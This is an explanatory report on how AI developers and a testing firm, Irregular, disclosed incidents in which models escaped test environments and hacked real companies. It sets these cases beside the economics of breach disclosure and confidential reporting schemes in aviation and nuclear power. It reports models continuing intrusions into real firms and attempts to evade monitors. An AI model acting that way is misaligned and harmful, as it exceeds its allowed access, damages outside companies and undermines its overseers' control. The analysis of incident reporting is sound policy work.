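| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face | 21 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular tests | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Tried all three on 27 July and reached two |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | August, from a further search | September | Had notified all affected parties by then |
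| OpenAI, Irregular tests | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | Says they received notice, but not when |
| Meta, Irregular tests | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | Irregular gives a general assurance |
| Google, Irregular tests | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | Says it made sure all three knew, but not when |

OpenAI's statement of 4 August also covered a third, unrelated incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. It detected a problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The institute identified 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. In one of those two, the model had used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The institute could see this connection because it had both developers' models in the same investigation,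 while either developer would have struggled to find it in its own records.

### What the companies that were entered learned

Only Anthropic has given a date for contacting the companies that its models entered during Irregular's tests. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware". The statement leaves unclear who told them and whether they heard in July or September. Google also informed federal authorities.

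Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. The firm wrote that it had ensured that affected parties received notice, but it gave no dates or number of companies, so its assurance is hard to check. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* wrongly reported that the post did not address notification.

The number of victims is uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular wrote that several models had attacked the same domain and that this incident involved "a few" of its customers. It seems that models from competing developers broke into the same company, one after another, so adding up the developers' figures would count it more than once. None of the developers has named the company. If it kept its logs, it may be the only party outside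 Irregular that could reconstruct what happened in full.

Many press reports placed the whole episode in May, when Google's incidents happened, but Anthropic's began earlier. The earliest of the first three it found happened in April, and the one it found last happened in January. At least one of Irregular's environments was therefore open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed. Irregular says that the problem showed up in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that logs from hacking tests are normally full of suspicious activity. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are consistent with that rate. Each developer had only a handful of bad runs to find, but a report of any one of them would have been enough for Irregular to check the environments it was using for the other developers.

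### The reasons for the delay

Irregular said it had timed its post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their own processes. But Google had not commented by then, and Irregular later said that it had told all the relevant developers in late July. Irregular may have known that Google did not plan an announcement, or it may have meant only the customers that did. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that when a reporter asked in early August whether other clients were affected, Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and it could not go into details. Irregular also had a commercial reason to let each developer speak first, since naming its clients' failures in public could lose it business.

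Google gave a different reason: it considered the incidents too minor to disclose because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it detected the mistake. Daily Excelsior's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a firm pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, and none of the three companies had invited Gemini. Google's argument that there was no damage is a more reasonable case for not alarming the public, provided that Google told the three companies promptly.

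OpenAI and Meta disclosed their Irregular incidents within about a week of learning of them, before finishing their investigations. OpenAI took much longer to publish its full account of the Hugging Face incident, saying it wanted to finish a review with outside advisers first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September that the company's wider review of its agents had been slower than it would have liked.

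These delays did less harm than the ones at Okta. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, so the open connection no longer put its customers at risk while Google stayed silent. Google's silence mattered more to other testing firms and the developers that used them. Anthropic's post gave them good reason to check their own environments, but they might have treated the problem as more urgent if they had known it had affected a fourth major developer.

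### One supplier failure or several

When Google confirmed its incidents, Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public had misread the whole series. She wrote that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had already identified Irregular as the link between Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

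Irregular goes further, writing that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" and came from a single test scenario. But according to Anthropic, each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Each company that a model entered had to trace its own stolen data and change its own passwords, so for the victims these were separate breaches.

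A supplier failure also doesn't explain what the models did with the open connection. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. Anthropic found that its Opus 4.7 model had identified its target as a real company and continued, while a newer research model stopped after detecting its mistake. Developers benefit from blaming the vendor, and Irregular benefits from attributing a string of embarrassing breaches to one configuration error that it has already corrected.

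The supplier reading is more useful for warning others, though. Irregular knew which developers had used the environments, just as Okta and Salesloft knew their customers, so it could reach the rest within days of Anthropic's alert. It was less able to warn the public, because it had four clients with different views of what deserved an announcement. Irregular has since called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, including rules agreed in advance for sharing records of what a model did.

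### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September, reported that these cases were among many more. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, and that the total could still grow.

The count covers any step by a frontier model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Examples include escaping a test environment, hijacking a website, setting up a message board and trying to get around a monitor. Some of the incidents come from tests in which the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and most have caused no known harm outside the company. Mills points out that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. The figure can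 therefore be true alongside Anthropic's much smaller one. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million records, but it was looking for Claude breaking into real systems.

Most of the events in the Axios count are therefore not breaches, and many are not even near misses. Some had consequences outside the laboratory, and the developer was not always the first to report them. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, told the Canadian government on 28 September about crude attempts in May and June to hack Canada's national archives. Transluce could not firmly attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled earlier activity it had traced to the company's agents. OpenAI then briefed Canadian officials.

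No outside body could usefully read tens of thousands of such reports, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that broad reporting rules would bury the serious cases. But those reports would have included the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and the network probing that they decided in June was no reason to stop the test. Neither had caused any known harm when staff saw it.

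## Why breached firms stay silent

A firm that reveals a breach suffers most of the harm from the disclosure, while the firms it warns get most of the benefit. That alone can keep honest managers quiet. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, first in sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, and later in companies that hackers have attacked.

### The cost of disclosure and the cost of silence

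Alder, the invented developer from the first section, has shut out its intruder and must decide whether to make the breach public. If it does, it will lose an amount L in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If it stays silent, the breach may still come out, with probability q, because an employee talks or the stolen records turn up for sale. Alder then loses L plus an extra amount P for having hidden the breach, such as a fine or a further loss of trust. Alder's average loss from staying silent is therefore q(L + P). A firm that considers only its own losses will stay silent whenever q(L + P) is less than L.

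Suppose publishing would cost Alder $20 million (L), the chance of exposure if it stays silent is 30 percent (q), and exposure would then cost it a further $30 million (P) on top of L. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million, so Alder says nothing. Publishing would cost less only if the chance of exposure were above L / (L + P), which is 40 percent.

A third option is to report the breach confidentially to a neutral intermediary. Suppose the report has a 10 percent chance of leaking, and that nobody could accuse Alder of hiding the breach once it had reported. The breach stays secret only if the report does not leak and the news does not come out some other way, and the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It becomes public with probability 0.37, so the average cost is 0.37 × 20 = 7.4 million, about half the cost of silence.

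If nobody punishes concealment, P is zero and silence costs only 0.3 × 20 = 6 million, so Alder goes back to saying nothing.

| Alder's choice | Chance that the breach becomes public | Cost if P is 30 | Cost if P is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Report confidentially | 0.37 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Say nothing | 0.3 | 15 | 6 |

If P is zero, reporting through a confidential channel that never leaked would cost Alder the same as silence, and even an afternoon of a lawyer's time would make silence cheaper. Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting but gives a firm no reason to report. In this example, a small penalty for concealment is enough to provide one, since a confidential report becomes cheaper than silence once P passes about 4.7 million. Alder would publish only if P exceeded about 46.7 million, ten times as much.

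A confidential report costs Alder less than silence only if outsiders accept it as honest. If customers learned of the breach and treated Alder as having hidden it, Alder would pay P as well. The report would then cost 0.37 × 50 = 18.5 million, more than silence. A firm has much less to fear from a channel that might leak than from one whose reports customers or a court could later hold against it. If Alder were fully protected from P, reporting would cost no more than silence at leak rates up to 64 percent.

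Now suppose ten other firms use the same customer-support tool and a warning would save each of them 4 million. Alder's calculation leaves out this total benefit of 40 million. With P at zero, Alder saves 1.4 million by not reporting confidentially, and the others lose 40 million. Even publication, which costs Alder 14 million more than silence, would leave the eleven firms better off as a group. Part of L isn't a loss to the group anyway, because a customer who leaves Alder for Birch only moves a sale from one firm to another. The 40 million depends on the warning arriving in time, though, and a warning may be worth much less to a firm whose records the intruder has already copied.

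The formula also leaves out what the reporting firm can learn in return. OpenAI and Hugging Face each solved half of its own investigation by comparing evidence with the other. A firm that expects such help has a selfish reason to make contact, but it has to do so before it knows whether the other firm has anything useful.

### Silence as a sign of bad news

According to one line of economic theory, firms should not be able to stay silent for long. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can stay silent. A seller with a full box will say so to get the best price. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 discloses too,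 and the same reasoning applies to each smaller number. Buyers therefore assume that a silent seller's box is empty, and every seller with at least one apple discloses.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best to reveal everything. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding.

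If this held for breaches, a company with a minor one would publish it quickly to prove it had not suffered a major one. But neither of Milgrom's conditions holds. Disclosure brings lawsuits even when the breach is small, and customers cannot tell whether there has been a breach at all. Unlike Grossman's buyers, who can see the box, Alder's customers see only a company with no announcements, which is also what they would see if nothing had happened.

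In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold news that would move the share price. In the one researchers later applied to breaches, investors don't know whether the manager has any news, so they mark a silent firm down only by the chance that it is hiding damage, multiplied by the average damage hidden.

If, for example, investors think that one firm in ten has had a breach, and that a breach is equally likely to do any amount of damage from 0 to 100, they will mark down a silent firm by about 5. A firm whose breach did less damage than that gains by disclosing it, and every other breached firm does better to stay silent, so only the mildest twentieth of breaches come out. If investors thought that eight firms in ten had been breached, the markdown would be 50 and half of the breaches would come out. Grossman's result holds only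 when investors are certain that every firm has something to report.

The worst breaches, which other firms most need to hear about, therefore stay hidden longest. Dye was writing about news that affects a firm's price but not its future earnings. Disclosing a breach can lower both, which gives the firm more reason to hide it.

Firms should be less tempted to stay silent when outsiders can tell which of them probably have news. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that firms disclose more as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. Google's announcement about the stolen Drift tokens gave outsiders this kind of clue, because it cast suspicion on every company known to use Drift. Yet most of the possible victims said nothing publicly at first. Few outsiders would have known which companies used Drift, so the suspicion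 may have been too diffuse to force any of them to speak.

### Share prices after disclosed and withheld attacks

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne looked for this pattern in the stock market and summarised their results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They collected 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when somebody else revealed it. The companies treated the other 86 attacks as too small to matter to investors.

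When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.3 percent over three days and 0.72 percent over a month, relative to the market. When someone else exposed an attack the company had withheld, the average falls over the same periods were 1.5 percent and 3.56 percent. Of the two three-day falls, only the one after exposure was large enough to distinguish from chance.

Amir, Levi and Livne conclude that companies hide their worst attacks, as Dye's theory predicts. Share prices alone can't establish this, because investors may be punishing the concealment as well as the damage. The other measures also support the conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a severity index from 0 to 10, and disclosed ones averaged 4.32. By the companies' own estimates, withheld attacks did about three times as much damage as disclosed ones, as a share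 of the company's value, but only 32 of these cases had estimates and the difference could be due to chance.

After controlling for the reported damage, the researchers found that withholding was associated with a further fall of about 2.3 percent. This is the closest this literature comes to measuring P, but it rests on 38 damage estimates and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

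They also estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40 percent chance that one has happened. They assumed that losses are evenly spread, which makes the worst disclosed attack twice as bad as the average. They therefore doubled the average monthly fall after disclosure and divided the result by the fall after exposure. Without that assumption, the method gives a minimum of 20 percent. Alder's break-even figure is also 40 percent, but this is a coincidence, because q is the chance that a breach will come out in future.

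The study cannot include attacks that nobody ever revealed, so it cannot estimate q. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while in a 2015 report the telecoms company Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. Most of those were probably at unlisted firms, so the gap overstates how much was concealed. Breaches that became public often did so in ways the company could not control. LinkedIn, for example, acknowledged a theft of 6.5 million encrypted passwords after the thieves posted them online to get help cracking them.

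Earlier research found that breaches barely affected share prices. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites an average fall of 0.37 percent around data breaches and an older study in which the effect shrank over time. These findings may understate the cost of the breaches that managers worry about, because most of the research relied on attacks that companies had chosen to disclose.

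Even a small percentage fall in a firm's share price can erase a lot of market value. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied news reports of 776 attacks on listed American firms from 2012 to 2022. Firms lost an average of 309 million dollars of market value on the day of the report and 619 million over three days. For a company worth 100 billion dollars, 309 million is only about 0.3 percent, and a few very large companies can pull a dollar average far above the typical loss. Losses were larger when prominent outlets covered the attack and when the firm had not been a victim before, so a firm has the most to lose from its first announcement. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, also found that prices fell after first-time hacks. The fall was short-lived, but the attacks affected the firms' policies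 for up to five years.

Small companies seem to suffer most when they disclose a breach. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings by 36 companies reporting serious incidents to the American markets regulator. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent. Shares in companies worth less than 2 billion dollars fell by an average of 7.49 percent, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43 percent. Block did not subtract movements in the wider market, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the breach. The study also counts each filing as a separate incident, although UnitedHealth's three filings were probably updates on a single attack.

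Size matters in shared breaches because the company with the list of victims is often much smaller than its customers. An embarrassing announcement would hurt Google far less than it would hurt a supplier with one product. Salesloft, Mixpanel and Irregular have no listed shares, so none of these studies would measure what disclosure cost them.

### Lawsuits, lost customers and attackers

Companies that keep quiet about an attack usually argue that it was immaterial. Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that the real reason is litigation, because lawsuits follow almost automatically once a company discloses. They did not test this directly, and their data complicate it. High-technology firms, which they consider the most likely to be sued, made up 22 percent of the companies that disclosed attacks but only 9 percent of those that withheld them. They attribute this to the risk of being sued for concealing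 an attack. Technology firms may also find and repair breaches faster.

Alder's formula counts a lawsuit over the breach in L, as a reason to stay silent, and a lawsuit over hiding the breach in P, as a reason to disclose. Once a company makes a breach public, its lawyers can expect the first kind. The second kind arises only if the secret comes out, perhaps years later, when somebody else may be running the company.

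A similar dispute arose when the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a national database of AI incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a well-designed system would reduce that risk. She argued that a company in court has to show it acted reasonably, and that one that took part in safety monitoring, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have documents to prove it.

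Jeanmarie's argument works best for a company that acted on what it learned. If a company reported a weakness and then didn't fix it, the same documents would show when it first knew. They also help less on the first night of a breach, when any useful warning will include guesses. Anthropic had to withdraw part of its July 2026 explanation within two months, and a plaintiff's lawyer could make heavy use of such a correction. Due diligence is a good reason to join a reporting scheme, but a company may still want a safe harbour before it sends a hurried first report.

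Customers may leave as well. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali list lost sales among the costs of an attack, along with fines and settlements, and note that trust takes a long time to rebuild. Suppliers of login or security software are especially exposed because trust is much of what they sell. Silence hurts careful companies too. Sean McGregor, who started a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. But a single company cannot produce those statistics by publishing its own failures, and the first to publish may look worse than its silent competitors.

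Companies also fear that an announcement will help attackers, since a public description of an unfixed flaw can show other intruders where to look. Sony said it needed to fix security flaws when it explained its short delay in announcing a 2011 breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts. This reason can justify a delay of a few days, but it is less plausible after several weeks. Amir, Levi and Livne found similar results when they counted only attacks that companies had withheld for at least 14, 21 or 30 days.

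Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when a company hides a breach, the attackers are the only outsiders who know about it. The fear of helping attackers is a much stronger argument against publishing than against a private call to Birch.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's AI technology. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told all staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board.

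The public learned of the breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system some fifteen months later, in July 2024, when anonymous sources described it to The New York Times. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not told the FBI or other law enforcement either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the company stayed silent partly because the intruder had taken no user or partner data. OpenAI also did not consider the attack a threat to national security, because it did not believe a foreign government was involved.

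Those reasons apply to the people OpenAI might have had a duty to notify, but not to other AI developers, which the intruder might have targeted next. Whether a warning would have helped those developers depends on how the intruder got in. If the intruder used a stolen password for one forum, rivals could have learned little from a warning. If the intruder exploited a flaw in software that several developers used, the ten firms in Alder's example are a fair comparison. OpenAI was probably the only company that could have known which method the intruder used.

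The case also shows what q depends on. OpenAI told its employees about the breach, and each one who knew was a possible source for a journalist. A company that wanted to keep q low would have told fewer people, which would have made it harder for staff to protect themselves or to press for better security. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, did press for it, writing to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

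Google's silence about the Irregular tests in 2026 ended in a similar way, when a newspaper asked about them. Exposure did not seem to harm the company much in either case, beyond some days of bad press. If managers elsewhere conclude that P is close to zero, they will find silence even more attractive.

### Whether competitors gain by sharing

A firm can warn its competitors without telling the public, and economists have modeled that choice separately. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) considers firms whose security knowledge is useful to one another. A firm that receives this knowledge spends less on its own security because it can reach the same protection more cheaply. Total security may go up or down, but all the firms can be better off. However, each firm would prefer to receive information without sharing its own. A firm that breaks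 the agreement still benefits from what the others send, so without some further incentive, firms stop sharing and invest too little in security.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They model two firms that compete on price for customers who care about security. In the model, sharing information and spending on security are complements, so more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms are larger and when their products are close substitutes. By this reasoning, the companies that train the leading AI models should be among the keenest to share, since they are large and sell similar products.

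Which model fits better probably depends on what the firms share. A finished repair fits the first model because it replaces work the recipient would otherwise have to do. The address of a suspect server fits the second model better, because it is useful only to a firm that keeps good logs and employs people to search them. Most early warnings in a shared breach are like the server address, so free-riding on them may be less of a danger than the first model suggests.

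Repeated dealings can also discourage free-riding. Suppose Alder and Birch each have one breach a year. Each warning costs the sender 1.4 million, as in the example above with no penalty for concealment, and saves the recipient 4 million. If they deal only once, each gains more by taking the other's warning and sending nothing. If they expect to keep dealing, a firm that cheats saves 1.4 million this year but loses a net gain of 2.6 million in every later year, because the other stops sharing. Cheating is profitable only if the firm thinks the relationship has less than a 35 percent chance of continuing each year.

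The example assumes that Birch can tell when Alder has cheated. But a firm that hears nothing from its partner cannot easily tell whether the partner is hiding a breach or has had none, the same uncertainty that lets firms stay silent in Dye's theory. Naghizadeh and Liu address this problem in *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016). They find that a shared assessment of how each firm has behaved, even an imperfect one, can help sustain cooperation where private impressions might not. Frontier developers are few and expect to deal with one another for years, which favours this kind of arrangement, but they would need someone to make the assessment.

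A government could instead require firms to report breaches and punish those that don't. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a regulator that audits firms and fines those with unreported breaches, which raises both q and P. But an audit cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme find it difficult to set a penalty at which mandatory reporting does more good than harm, even with optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

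A firm may stay silent because it does not know it has been breached. Okta, for example, at first did not believe its customers' warnings. An auditor visiting on 10 October 2023 would have found an unreported breach but no concealment. A heavy fine would have punished slow detection, which may be worth discouraging, but it would not have made Okta report a breach it did not know about.

### Flaw reports that stay with one developer

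AI developers also receive reports about weaknesses from outside researchers. Sharing these with other developers should be easier than admitting a breach, because a weakness may have harmed nobody and often affects every developer's models. For example, some attacks that make one model ignore its safety rules also work on many others.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher who wants every affected company to know usually has to fill in a separate form for each.

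They suggest that competition discourages developers from sharing, but they did not test that explanation. Developers might also pass reports to each other privately, which a comparison of public forms would not reveal. Eight of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and Google's, provide for some coordination with other organisations. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that close competitors gain most from sharing. It also suggests that fear of embarrassment is only part of the problem, because a developer has much less to lose from a stranger's report of a common weakness than from news of its own breach.

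Longpre and colleagues responded by building a tool, also called FLARE-AI. A researcher fills in one form, and the system suggests which developers, government agencies and public databases should receive it. The researcher chooses among them, so a report can reach several competing developers without any of them having to share it with the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design. By default the system keeps no copies of the reports, because a central store of unrepaired weaknesses would be a target for attackers.

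## Confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power

In the early 1970s, American pilots had much the same reason as a breached firm to keep quiet about a mistake, because the regulator could punish them for it as well as learn from it. A crash near Washington in December 1974 led the government to offer them some protection.

### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was heading through cloud towards Dulles airport, still 44 miles away, when a controller cleared it to approach runway 12. The captain took this as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet, the height the side view of the chart gave for the start of the final approach. The overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a stretch nearby, but the captain decided that this did not apply to the flight's route. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people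 on board died.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, but missed the mountain and landed safely. They realised their mistake when they studied the chart afterwards, and reported it to a safety scheme that their airline had started that January. The airline had promised not to punish pilots who used the scheme or identify them to outsiders. The official investigation report, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), does not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United.

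United discussed the episode with staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, in the Dulles control tower, although NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the airline shared it only within the company. After that conversation, United believed that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and normally watch the flight on radar. Several United pilots read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything. It sent its own crews a notice about approach clearances, but no other airline's pilots received one.

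A wider warning might not have prevented the crash of Flight 514. TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach", as had the US Air Force. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who received a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely. Still, a warning about runway 12 at Dulles would have been harder to overlook than a general concern about the phrase. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, regretted that United's safety message had not received "broad and timely dissemination".

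### Why NASA holds the reports

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA for a reporting system with immunity. The FAA started one in the spring of 1975, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, but soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else. That August it signed an agreement with NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

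The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity offered to people who file reports, while NASA sets its policy and runs it. Many of the analysts are retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. NASA is therefore a neutral intermediary between the people who make mistakes and the agency that could punish them.

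### One report from filing to alert

NASA's newsletter *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (August 2026) printed a report from a private pilot flying up the California coast. The pilot had radioed controllers at least four times without an answer and descended to pass beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey. While turning to follow the shoreline, the pilot strayed half a mile into that airspace, noticed, and left after about a minute. Nobody was harmed, but entering such airspace without permission is normally a violation.

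Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, online or by post. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved, and NASA destroys the original report.

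Some reports receive a fuller analysis and then enter a public database. The printed version of the Monterey report still includes the place, the radio frequency and the pilot's suggestion of a new relay station on a nearby ridge, because other pilots and the FAA can use those details.

If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible but cannot order it to act. After an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway.

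The FAA may still hear about the pilot's violation from another source, such as radar. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens then. The agency may record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
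- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed, so the pilot can claim the waiver without showing the FAA the report. Because of the deadline, pilots often have to decide whether to file before they know if anyone else noticed the incident. The waiver gives them a selfish reason to report, which confidentiality alone does not.

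The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. Its examples of crimes include hijackings and bomb threats, in which the crew are victims.

### What the reports cannot count

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its first years. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 35 alerts. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports. According to the FAA, no reporter's confidentiality has ever been broken.

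These numbers do not show how often incidents happen. In its notes on the database, the FAA explains that some people do not report an event because they have never heard of the system or do not think the event is serious enough. Nobody checks most of the accounts. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or more people may have decided to report it. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, though it considers them very effective for finding hazards.

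The collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed how large the gap between reported and actual close calls could be. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, presented the agency's analysis to the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). In the four years before the crash, pilots and controllers had reported more than 1.5 close calls a month near the airport through ASRS and several other systems. Flight-tracking data showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month. Airline pilots near the airport received collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend about 15 times a month. These figures count different things, and a pilot who could see the other aircraft had little reason to report it. Even so, the reports alone would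 have made close encounters seem much rarer than they were.

Some events are almost always reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. The evidence, such as a dead bird or a dented wing, is hard to miss, and pilots don't expect to lose their licences over these collisions.

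More reports alone might not have prevented the Washington collision, because the FAA already had the tracking data. Its reviewers mostly checked each case for a broken rule and missed the pattern. Controllers at the airport proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA did not move it. Some air traffic staff also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising problems, and a waiver from the regulator does little to reassure people who fear their own managers. The Washington Examiner reported an NTSB official's finding that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

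The helicopter operators were in a position much like Birch's. They were largely unaware that their aircraft kept setting off alarms in airliners, and one of them changed its procedures once it found out. Homendy said the FAA had no established process for telling the other party, and the NTSB recommended that it create one that does so while the data still exist. NASA's reports could not easily serve this purpose, since its analysts remove the identities of the reporter and the other people involved.

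### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry had a case similar to the United warning. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and the reactor partly melted. The presidential inquiry found that much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at a similar plant in Ohio, without causing harm. Engineers at the company that made both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but those customers had received no clear warning.

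The companies that ran American plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year and have paid for it ever since. It collects reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes, draws lessons from them for other plants, and sends these to its members, usually without naming the plant involved. It also sends teams to inspect every plant. Some of the inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other companies, who know from their own plants where weaknesses can be hidden.

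INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 4. It does not publish the grades but shows them to the chief executives of member companies when they meet, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. According to slides on the institute published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, if a company does not improve, INPO raises the matter with its leaders, as far up as the board, and the pressure can lead to executives losing their jobs or a plant closing. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, but it emerged with more authority after a review by senior executives.

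The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance and how much cover it can get. Plant owners largely insure one another, so they have a direct interest in each other's grades. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports that the industry's mutual insurer can demand an extra payment of ten times a member's annual premium. Federal rules, set out in the eCFR, also make reactor owners share the largest losses that an accident causes to the public, whichever of them had the accident. The formula is:

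owner's payment = excess losses × (owner's maximum payment ÷ sum of all owners' maximum payments)

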